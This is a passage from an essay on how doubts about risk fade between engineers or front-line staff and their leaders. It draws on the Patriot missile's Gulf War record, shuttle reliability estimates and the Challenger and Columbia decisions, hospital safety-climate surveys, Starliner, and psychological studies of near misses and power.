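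A Patriot explodes beside its target and sprays it with fragments. The House Government Operations Committee's *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* describes how this misled crews about whether they had destroyed a Scud. The computer recorded a "probable kill" if the missile exploded near where it expected the Scud to be. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to work, and the computer would still record a probable kill. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets.

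Nobody was closer to the weapon's use than the Patriot crews, and they were badly overconfident. Davis found several cases in which they reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. They saw the launch, the screen and the flash, but the warhead came down somewhere else. Israelis were better placed to see the results. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more. On the first day, batteries in Israel reported hitting missiles that then exploded on the ground.

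After the war, a small team from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon carried out the Army's assessment. The project manager's figure of about 70% relied on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that another Army office had compiled from telephone calls. Its owner told GAO that it was only a way to keep up with events in the Gulf, and was not surprised that it had gaps. The other was a draft report by an engineer who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after the crater had been filled in. The report counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage, although some units had never looked for any. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

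This case fits the certainty trough better than anything in the missile accuracy dispute. The people who compiled the documents knew the weaknesses in them, but the official who used the documents presented a success rate. However, the project office withdrew the assessment for further work before sending it to Army headquarters, and told GAO that it had also noticed the problems.

Some of the false confidence came from how the Army scored Patriot engagements. Hildreth (1992) noted in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress, that the Army had to mark each engagement as a destroyed warhead, a diverted missile or a failure, with no option for "probably" or "unknown". Hildreth found only one claimed warhead kill with credible data at every step, from the Scud's launch to the state of the ground afterwards.

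GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, which brings the total to the Army's 25%. GAO concluded that the data needed to work out the Patriot's true success rate did not exist, so the 9% should not be read as that rate.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, went further, arguing from television footage that the Patriots had destroyed no warheads. Supporters of the Patriot answered that a Scud could travel 35 metres between frames, so a hit would look like a near miss. That can't explain the misses of hundreds of metres that Postol reported, but the experts consulted for GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) did not think such videos could reliably show how many warheads the Patriots had hit. Postol was far from the programme and very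 certain, which fits Collins's account of distance better than MacKenzie's curve.

The Army and Raytheon rejected the House committee's findings. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, a Raytheon manager argues that the Patriot succeeded because Israel stayed out of the war and the coalition held together. That may be true, but it is a political claim, and a soldier could not use it to judge whether the next Scud would get through.

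The House committee thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know that their claims were false. If so, they were sincerely overconfident, and the distance that mattered was between them and the evidence of where the warheads had landed. Not every senior officer was so confident. Hildreth quotes Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, who told reporters at the Pentagon on 25 January 1991 that it was very hard to know what had happened in an attack within hours, and that in some cases nobody would ever know for certain.

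Doubts about the Patriot also reached people in the Army who acted on them, but the fix came a day late. In February 1991 the Army received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours without a break, and it changed the software within about two weeks. On 25 February, a battery in the Saudi city of Dhahran that had been running for more than 100 hours looked for a Scud in the wrong part of the sky. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense*, the new software reached Dhahran the next day.

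### Admirals who worried more than the designers

In the US Navy, senior officers sometimes pushed for more caution than the builders wanted. Robert Barr took charge of ship survivability for the Navy's surface fleet in March 1983, soon after fires from missile hits destroyed British ships in the Falklands War. In a memoir that Klopcic and Reed collected, Barr recalls that a board of senior officers asked to review the Navy's work on fire protection and survivability, but there were no formal programmes to review. In 1984 the board ordered the Navy to correct every existing weakness in its ships within two years.

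After a year of work, planners estimated that this would cost $5.8 billion and take more than five years, so the Navy could afford only the most urgent changes. The Navy's leaders also funded a method for calculating which improvements were worth their cost. According to Barr, the ship designers resisted it so strongly that the command responsible never spent the money.

The designers' distance from the ships' use could explain this, because the senior officers spoke for the crews who would have to fight the fires and the designers did not. But Barr was promoting the changes, and the designers may have objected to the method without thinking the ships were safe.

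### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

Most of these cases are well known because someone complained, Congress held hearings and investigators wrote reports. When managers trust a weapon and it works, nobody holds a hearing. Suppose testers have serious doubts about 40 weapons and are right about ten. If only those ten lead to an inquiry, a historian who reads the inquiries will find that the testers were right every time, even though they were right only a quarter of the time.

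The Gulf War offers a wider sample because many weapons were used in it. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products* says that American weapons generally performed very well and treats the Patriot as an exception. The Patriot did better in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it engaged nine ballistic missiles. Other sensors tracked enough of these engagements to support a count of eight successes and one probable success. With only nine engagements, the true failure rate could be as high as 28% even if all nine succeeded.

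Looking only at failures can also hide overconfidence about weapons that work. In a later study of the Gulf War, GAO found that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 41% to 60% of its bombs. GAO considered that highly effective, but the Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had all reported 80%.

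## How far apart are leaders and engineers where both were asked?

Investigators of weapons programmes recorded arguments more often than numbers, so it is hard to say how far apart leaders and engineers were. Better figures exist for the space shuttle. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission on the accident and interviewed engineers and managers about the shuttle's reliability. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the commission's report, gives two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight: about 1 in 100 from working engineers and 1 in 100,000 from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

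### Four estimates for the same engines

The estimates for the shuttle's main engines show a different split from those overall figures, which suggest that engineers had doubts and managers did not. Feynman spoke to engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines for NASA, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The estimates below give the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. The last column gives the chance that all 135 flights the shuttle eventually made would avoid such a failure, if the estimate was right.

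| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of 135 flights without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |
| Marshall's engineers | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Rocketdyne's engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, thought a failure about 33 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did. Their estimate was closer to that of NASA's managers, differing by a factor of ten. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, but they were judging their own firm's product. The most worried person was a consultant from outside both organisations. Lahsen found much the same among climate modellers.

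Feynman also made a rough estimate of the engEngine failure rate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight, so that meant 1 failure in 500 per engine per flight, before counting known faults that were still unfixed. Even in the second half of the record, the engines had failed about once in every 80 flights' worth of running. Getting from that rate to 1 in 10,000 requires assuming that nearly all the repairs worked or that nearly all failures in flight would be harmless.

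No main engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, which fits Rocketdyne's estimate better than the independent engineer's. But even if the Marshall engineers' estimate had been exactly right, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of no such loss. The estimates are also only loosely comparable with this record, because a mission can fail without the loss of the shuttle, and engineers were still correcting faults in the engines when they gave the estimates.

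### What 135 flights showed

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Challenger was lost after a seal in a booster rocket failed, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. If management's figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

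The engineers may have been overconfident too. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), by a NASA analyst, applied the agency's most recent risk model to the shuttle as it had been at earlier points in its history. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. An earlier newspaper account, quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011), put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. By any of these figures, the early shuttle was roughly ten times as dangerous as the engineers thought and 10,000 times as dangerous as management thought.

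Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. It then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive, and more debris began to hit the shuttle. The changes after Columbia lowered it by about 35%. By the end of the programme, the risk was just over a tenth of what it had been at the start.

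These estimates come from a model built by people who knew which faults had destroyed two shuttles. If the risk had been 1 in 10, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of making 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger. So either NASA was lucky or the model somewhat overestimates the risk in the early years.

Even so, hindsight helps to explain how the engineers could have been too confident. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time, because some dangers were unknown and people had underrated others. They found a similar shortfall for nuclear reactors. The first full study of reactor risk in the United States predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world's commercial reactors have had about one in 5,000. People who work closely with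 a machine learn about the faults it has already shown, but a different fault may destroy it.

The simplest method, counting past failures, gave a fairly good estimate. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, checked the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. Since the shuttle had two boosters, even a 1 in 100 risk for each would mean about 1 in 50 for the pair. Ullian's count required no special knowledge of the shuttle, but it implied a higher risk than the shuttle's own engineers estimated.

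### Did managers believe the figure?

Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 is evidence of overconfidence only if managers believed it. There is some evidence that it was first produced for official paperwork. NASA needed a safety analysis because it planned to launch space probes powered by plutonium, which an accident could scatter. In a document of February 1985, it set aside the record of earlier rockets because they had carried no crew, and argued that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

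Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, collected more of this history in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019). A contractor studying shuttle risk found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 flights. The study's NASA sponsor decided to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers saw "no quantitative justification at all" for the risk levels and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. In NASA's internal analysis, the chance of a booster failure was 1 in 100,000.

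But at least one senior official seems to have meant it. According to Jones, NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 after the accident, based on engineering judgement, when defending that number would have made him look unreasonable. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a later NASA paper, also describes the figure as what managers "thought and testified". Feynman left open whether managers had exaggerated to protect NASA's funding or were sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers. He did not record how many managers held the view, so the chief engineer's sincerity doesn't show that the others were sincere.

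Feynman interviewed the engineers after they had seen a shuttle destroyed, which may have made them more pessimistic than they had been a year earlier. Hindsight can't explain the whole gap, though, because the contractor and the Air Force had reached their figures before the accident.

NASA had little else to compare with the managers' figure because it had given up numerical risk analysis during the Apollo moon programme. An early calculation for Apollo suggested that 30 astronauts would die before three came safely back from the moon. NASA's leaders took this seriously, but the administrator feared that the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and NASA cancelled the work. No astronauts then died in space during Apollo. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything", and many people at NASA concluded that the analysis had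 been too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough.

Jones draws the opposite lesson, that Apollo did better than the calculated odds because everyone was frightened by them and reduced the risk. This is hard to test against the other explanation, that the calculation was wrong. In either case, the leaders who stopped the analysis took Apollo's risk seriously, since they believed the bad estimate even though they kept it quiet. The managers who came after them had no such estimate.

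### Surveys in hospitals

Feynman heard from an unknown number of people in one programme, while hospital researchers have asked many thousands of staff the same questions at every rank. Nurses and doctors are the first to see when care goes wrong, although they don't test their hospital the way an engineer tests a rocket. Senior managers mostly hear about these failures from others.

The surveys measure safety climate, which is how seriously staff think their workplace takes safety. A typical question is whether people expect punishment for reporting a mistake. Researchers count an answer as "problematic" if it points to a poor climate. A manager who gives problematic answers to 12% of the questions has not estimated that something will go wrong 12% of the time. The surveys can therefore show that leaders have a more favourable view than their staff, but they cannot show on their own that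 the leaders are overconfident.

*Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports in *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level* that 12.4% of senior managers' answers were problematic, compared with 17.6% of front-line workers' answers, with supervisors in between. The gap was much wider for fear of blame or punishment for a mistake, at 18.8% for senior managers and 33.8% for front-line workers.

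The size of the gap depended on profession. Among nurses, problematic answers rose from 11.5% for senior managers to 19.1% on the wards. Among doctors they hardly changed, at 16.1% for senior managers and 17.0% for the front line. Singer and colleagues suggest that this is because most doctors who become managers still treat patients, whereas most other senior managers stop working at the bedside. If so, these doctors still see the evidence after they are promoted, and so keep their doubts. The survey can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the kinds of doctors and nurses who go into management.

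About 30% of respondents said they had come across unsafe care, and that share varied little with rank. Senior managers still judged the hospital's safety climate more favourably than nurses did.

A larger and more recent collection of surveys has the same feature. In AHRQ's *2022 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report Appendixes* (2022), 80% of supervisors, managers and senior leaders (15,322 people) rated safety in their own unit as excellent or very good, compared with 59% of nurses (65,152 people). Among the leaders, 89% agreed that management's actions showed that safety was a top priority, compared with 66% of the nurses. But nearly equal shares, 56% of leaders and 57% of nurses, said that important information did not often go missing when patients moved between units. For shift changes the figures were 64% and 65%.

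This pattern may arise not from distance but because each group, like Rocketdyne's engineers, is most positive about the things it is responsible for. Managers rate management's concern for safety highly, but they are rating their own work. Handovers are largely the nurses' own work, and nurses are as positive about them as their managers are.

In a 2023 Press Ganey survey of over a million health workers, rank seems to matter more than distance from patients in how people rate their organisation's safety culture. *How 13 roles rate their hospital’s safety culture*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports an average rating of 4.53 out of 5 from senior managers and 4.21 from other managers, while the averages for all other roles were between 3.91 and 4.06. Professionals in non-clinical jobs gave almost the same average rating (4.06) as doctors (4.03), though doctors see far more of what happens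 to patients.

Only one of these studies comes close to testing who was right. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared survey answers from 91 hospitals with records of possible harm to patients, such as complications that better care might have prevented. Patients had fewer of these problems in hospitals where front-line staff rated the safety climate higher, but senior managers' ratings did not predict them. This is decent evidence that front-line staff knew more. However, a hospital has far fewer senior managers than nurses, so the managers' average is less reliable and would predict outcomes less well even if each manager were just as perceptive.

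### Surveys that found little gap or the reverse

At 149 Californian hospitals, the people closer to the problem were more positive. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) compared infection preventionists, who track and try to prevent infections that patients catch in hospital, with directors of quality. The preventionists rated senior management's commitment to safety at 21.4, while the directors rated it at 20.4. The difference is small, and fewer than half of the eligible hospitals answered both surveys. The ratings also measure confidence in managers rather than in the care itself, and a director who deals with senior managers every week may have more reason to be disappointed in them.

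Surveys of Chinese hospitals gave mixed results. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, 7.45% of managers' answers were problematic, compared with 10.19% of doctors', which fits the usual pattern of managers being more positive. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* also found managers slightly more positive overall, but more negative than doctors and nurses on some subjects. On psychological safety, meaning whether people feel able to speak up, 11.4% of managers' answers were problematic, compared with 7.0% of doctors' and 6.5% of nurses'. Managers were also the most critical of the three groups on whether the hospital learned from its mistakes.

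### Starliner

NASA's recent trouble with Boeing's Starliner capsule produced evidence from every rank on a single safety decision. In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts, Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers got four working again, and the capsule docked. Engineers and managers then spent the summer arguing over whether it was safe enough to bring the astronauts home.

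An independent team later interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and NASA released the team's report in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some interviewees thought that forceful figures in Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme, which managed the contract, presented data too optimistically and seemed to be lobbying. One person compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA's staff had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. According to the investigators' summary, reprinted by SpaceQ (2026), people saw the leaders of both organisations as too tolerant of risk and "dismissive of dissenting views".

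Rank only partly explained the split. NASA teams outside the commercial crew programme felt shut out of important decisions, while the programme felt overwhelmed by outside advice. The programme wanted two companies able to fly astronauts in case one had to stop, and NASA now accepts that this aim influenced engineering decisions. Commitment to Starliner therefore explains the split at least as well as distance from the test data does. MacKenzie would expect managers in the trough to have that commitment, but a Boeing engineer could share it.

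The interviews are limited as evidence of a confidence gap because people were speaking in hindsight. They were also describing other people's attitudes, and no one appears to have asked managers and engineers in August 2024 to write down the chance of losing the crew. Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator who released the report and blamed the agency's leadership, had twice flown on SpaceX's rival capsule. But the team had finished the report in November 2025, the month before he took office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

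NASA decided against the optimists in those meetings and sent Starliner back empty in September 2024. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed safely, but one landing can't settle which side was right. Its defenders could say that the crew would have survived, but another thruster failed on the way down, and according to the investigators, losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board.

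## Why does doubt fade on its way to decision-makers?

The complaint that NASA's staff had to prove Starliner unsafe resembled one that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, made about the Challenger launch in 1986. On the evening of 27 January, they advised NASA not to launch the next morning because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. By midnight the company had reversed its advice, and the next day a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

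The commission took testimony at every rank and collected the memos and slides, so readers can trace what happened to the doubts about the seals over more than eight years.

### How a damaged seal became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a back-up, and hot gas was not supposed to touch either. In a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the back-up ring useless. Engineers at Thiokol, the contractor, did not think the test showed a serious problem. At that stage the doubters were engineers at the customer, NASA's Marshall centre, who called the design unacceptable in 1977. In a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's defence of it "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to the memo.

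On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings by 53 thousandths of an inch (1.3 millimetres). Nobody mentioned this at the readiness reviews for the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch. A ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in the laboratory, and NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, later cited a wider margin to the commission. He said a ring had also sealed with 125 thousandths missing, about two and a half times the worst damage on any joint between segments.

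Officials also spoke of "a safety factor of three", because gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre and rings in tests had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Feynman thought they were misusing the term. Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of three design it to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve drawn through scattered data, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

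In April 1985 a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and only the back-up ring held. Mulloy and his colleagues concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that the pressure in the pre-launch leak test had been too low to reveal the fault, so they doubled it. But the leak test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and both NASA and Thiokol knew that these holes let hot gas through. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

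The Presidential Commission traced how the language of the reviews changed from flight to flight as the damage continued. Erosion was described as "acceptable" in March 1984, "allowable" that September, and "within experience base" a year later. At the top-level review in December 1985, the latest flight was reported to have produced no anomalies, although gas had eroded rings in both nozzle joints.

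The warning about cold weather disappeared faster. In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its booster seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and soot got past two of them. In February, Thiokol's 18-page briefing to Marshall concluded that low temperature had made such leaks more likely. By the top-level review nine days later, the briefing had been reduced to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

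The formal problem-tracking system did no better. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, meaning it should not fly until someone had dealt with the seals, and then waived it for six flights in a row. The two levels of management above Marshall did not know about the constraint. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems, and Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer still working on a repair, wrote the request to close this one. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

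Lost information cannot be the whole explanation, because some people at the top had seen the evidence. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage and recommended that flights continue. Headquarters accepted the recommendation, though the commission later thought the history was enough to require a repair before the next flight.

### The night before the launch

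At 2 p.m. on 27 January, NASA's managers discussed how freezing weather would affect the water pipes at the launch pad, and asked everyone to call if they saw a problem. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met half an hour later, having just learned of the forecast. By 8:45 p.m. they were on a call with Marshall and the launch site in Florida. They recommended delaying the launch until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

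Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, explained that cold rubber would be slower to fill the gap, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy objected to inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might keep NASA from flying until April.

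Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said it was time for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch. When they rejoined the call and gave the new recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

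Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Feynman remarked at the hearing that nobody could have proved it, because five of the seals held even on the flight that killed the crew. Demanding proof of failure effectively means requiring a probability close to 100%. Yet if losing a shuttle is even a hundred times as bad as a delay, it makes sense to wait once the extra risk from the cold passes 1%. Boisjoly could not show that the seals were certain to fail, but the coldest flight so far had suffered the worst leak of soot past the rings, and that evidence could support a risk above 1%.

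Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to pass the doubts further up NASA. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might delay the ships that recovered the boosters, but they did not mention the seals. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that everyone now agreed.

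Mulloy defended this after the accident, saying that the launch had broken no written rule and that people at his level settled many problems that Aldrich never heard about. His description of the system was fair. Unresolved problems went up the hierarchy, and this one was officially resolved once Thiokol changed its mind. Aldrich would have learned more from hearing about the contractor's initial objection than from hearing about its final approval.

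### Were the engineers overruled, or did everyone drift?

In the best-known account of Challenger, managers knew about the danger and overruled the engineers. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's version, in which managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years researching the launch decision, argues instead in *NASA Cultures* that engineers and managers had together come to accept the damage to the joints. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a warning sign as normal because earlier instances did no harm.

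According to Vaughan, new problems turned up on many parts of the shuttle on every flight, so one more did not seem alarming at the time. The signals were also mixed. A flight with damage might be followed by one with none, which led people to conclude that they had fixed the cause. Some signals seemed too unusual to recur, while others were so frequent that they became routine. Once engineers had calculated that the first damage was tolerable, each later decision started from that precedent. Senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for analysis, so they approved a judgement they could not check independently. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding information.

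Many of the engineers' papers from 1984 and 1985 contain the case for flying, not the objections one would expect if managers had been overruling engineers all along. In its own February 1985 analysis, Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued for a delay at the launch site, had written to NASA seven weeks earlier to ask it to close the seal problem. Even Boisjoly testified that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for flying at normal temperatures.

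Both groups also missed the best evidence they had. On the last evening they looked only at flights with damaged seals, which had occurred at both warm and cold temperatures. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage between segments on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after it knew the results. Still, no one on the call compared the damaged and undamaged flights, though anyone there could have.

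By the second half of 1985, however, some of Thiokol's engineers no longer shared the general view. In July Boisjoly wrote to Lund that flying without fear of failure had been a mistake and that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the boosters, began a report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were holding up work on a repair. Both documents were written before the accident, so hindsight can't explain the concerns in them. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the seals, but admitted he had not said so to "the right people". On the final night, no Thiokol engineer spoke in favour of launching, according to Boisjoly, and four managers made the decision without the engineers.

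Vaughan's account fits the years up to mid-1985 very well and the last six months less well. The split was not simply between engineers and managers. Hardy discussed the data with several of his technical advisers at Marshall during the break in the call, and said that none of them disagreed with his reading. The testimony contains no evidence that any manager privately thought the launch too dangerous, which is what would show that managers knowingly gambled. Lund was uneasy, but said he could not prove a danger. The commission concluded that project managers had not regarded the erosion as critical. It also concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to please a major customer, though Mason denied that NASA's remarks had affected him much.

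The loss of Columbia in 2003 further supports Vaughan's explanation. If a few managers had caused the Challenger accident, different managers should have prevented the second. Instead, NASA accepted repeated strikes by foam from the fuel tank much as it had accepted damaged seals, and this time engineers did not write a series of worried memos before the last flight. The official inquiry also blamed the agency's history and organisation, but this is not independent support, since Vaughan worked for the inquiry and wrote most of the relevant chapter.

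### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion, so the recipient can't see how weak the evidence was. No large organisation could work otherwise, because nobody at the top has time to read everything. The reduction of Thiokol's 18 pages to a single chart is a good example, and the Columbia inquiry found a better one.

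A large piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, and engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the shuttle could land safely. They used a computer model, called Crater, that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides on which they presented their results. The title announced that test data showed "conservatism", because the model had tended to predict more damage than the tests produced. The last lines of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything the tests had covered. (Later analysis reduced this to about 400 times.)

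This briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts, but it was a three-minute item when the managers in charge of the flight met. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

The board printed an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, who blamed the PowerPoint format for burying the crucial comparison under several levels of bullet points. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence*, not everyone accepts his analysis or his general hostility to PowerPoint. The format was probably a minor cause, because the analysts chose the reassuring title themselves and a careful reader could still find the figure of 1,920. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Texas, and the Texas team was doing it for the first time without supervision from the more experienced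 engineers. The board concluded that the team had misread the model. Much of the doubt had therefore disappeared before any manager saw the slide.

Other engineers were worried but could not get their concerns to the managers. Spaceflight Now reports three requests for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit and, by the board's count, at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers turned down the request from the team assessing the damage, so the team had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Engineers at two NASA centres shared their concerns with colleagues by e-mail, but those e-mails never reached the managers' meetings.

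People also soften bad news deliberately. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace asked software project managers about the progress reports they sent to their superiors. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), they estimated that the managers biased about 60% of their reports, twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. This evidence comes from software managers rather than rocket engineers, and it relies on what the managers admitted. But it also covers people who exaggerate bad news, whom the accident inquiries miss. A superior who suspects exaggeration has a reason to discount a genuine warning.

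### Near misses and the effects of power

A damaged seal that holds is mildly reassuring because it survived, but alarming because the joint does not work as its designers intended. The reassuring part is easier to notice. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge the manager of an imaginary unmanned mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in some versions, failed in others, and escaped failure only by luck in the rest. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

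Only luck changed in the story, so the experiment isolates its effect. It does not compare testers with managers, but there is no obvious reason why engineers would be immune to that effect. This fits Vaughan's view that both groups drifted.

Columbia's managers treated a real near miss in the same way. A few months before the accident, foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank and struck a booster. The next readiness review repeated earlier arguments that foam was harmless, and the shuttle flew safely. The review for Columbia's flight left out the incident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's management had come to regard foam losses as a maintenance issue between flights, even though they violated the design requirements. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the team managing the flight looked up the argument for continuing to fly after the earlier strike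 and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. At least one decision-maker could therefore see that the reasoning was weak, but the team still concluded that the foam posed no danger.

Near misses can mislead people at any rank, but power may make leaders especially prone to overconfidence. Nathanael Fast, Niro Sivanathan and colleagues ran five experiments for *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, published in 2012. In some, they asked people to recall a time when they had power over others, and in one they assigned people to more or less powerful roles. Those who felt powerful were more overconfident about what they knew and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in their role.

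In four studies published in 2011 as *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice. One was a survey of working professionals, who reported their own power and whose co-workers reported how much advice they took. In the other three, people made estimates and could revise them after seeing someone else's. Greater confidence explained part of the effect, and in the last study the more powerful people were also less accurate.

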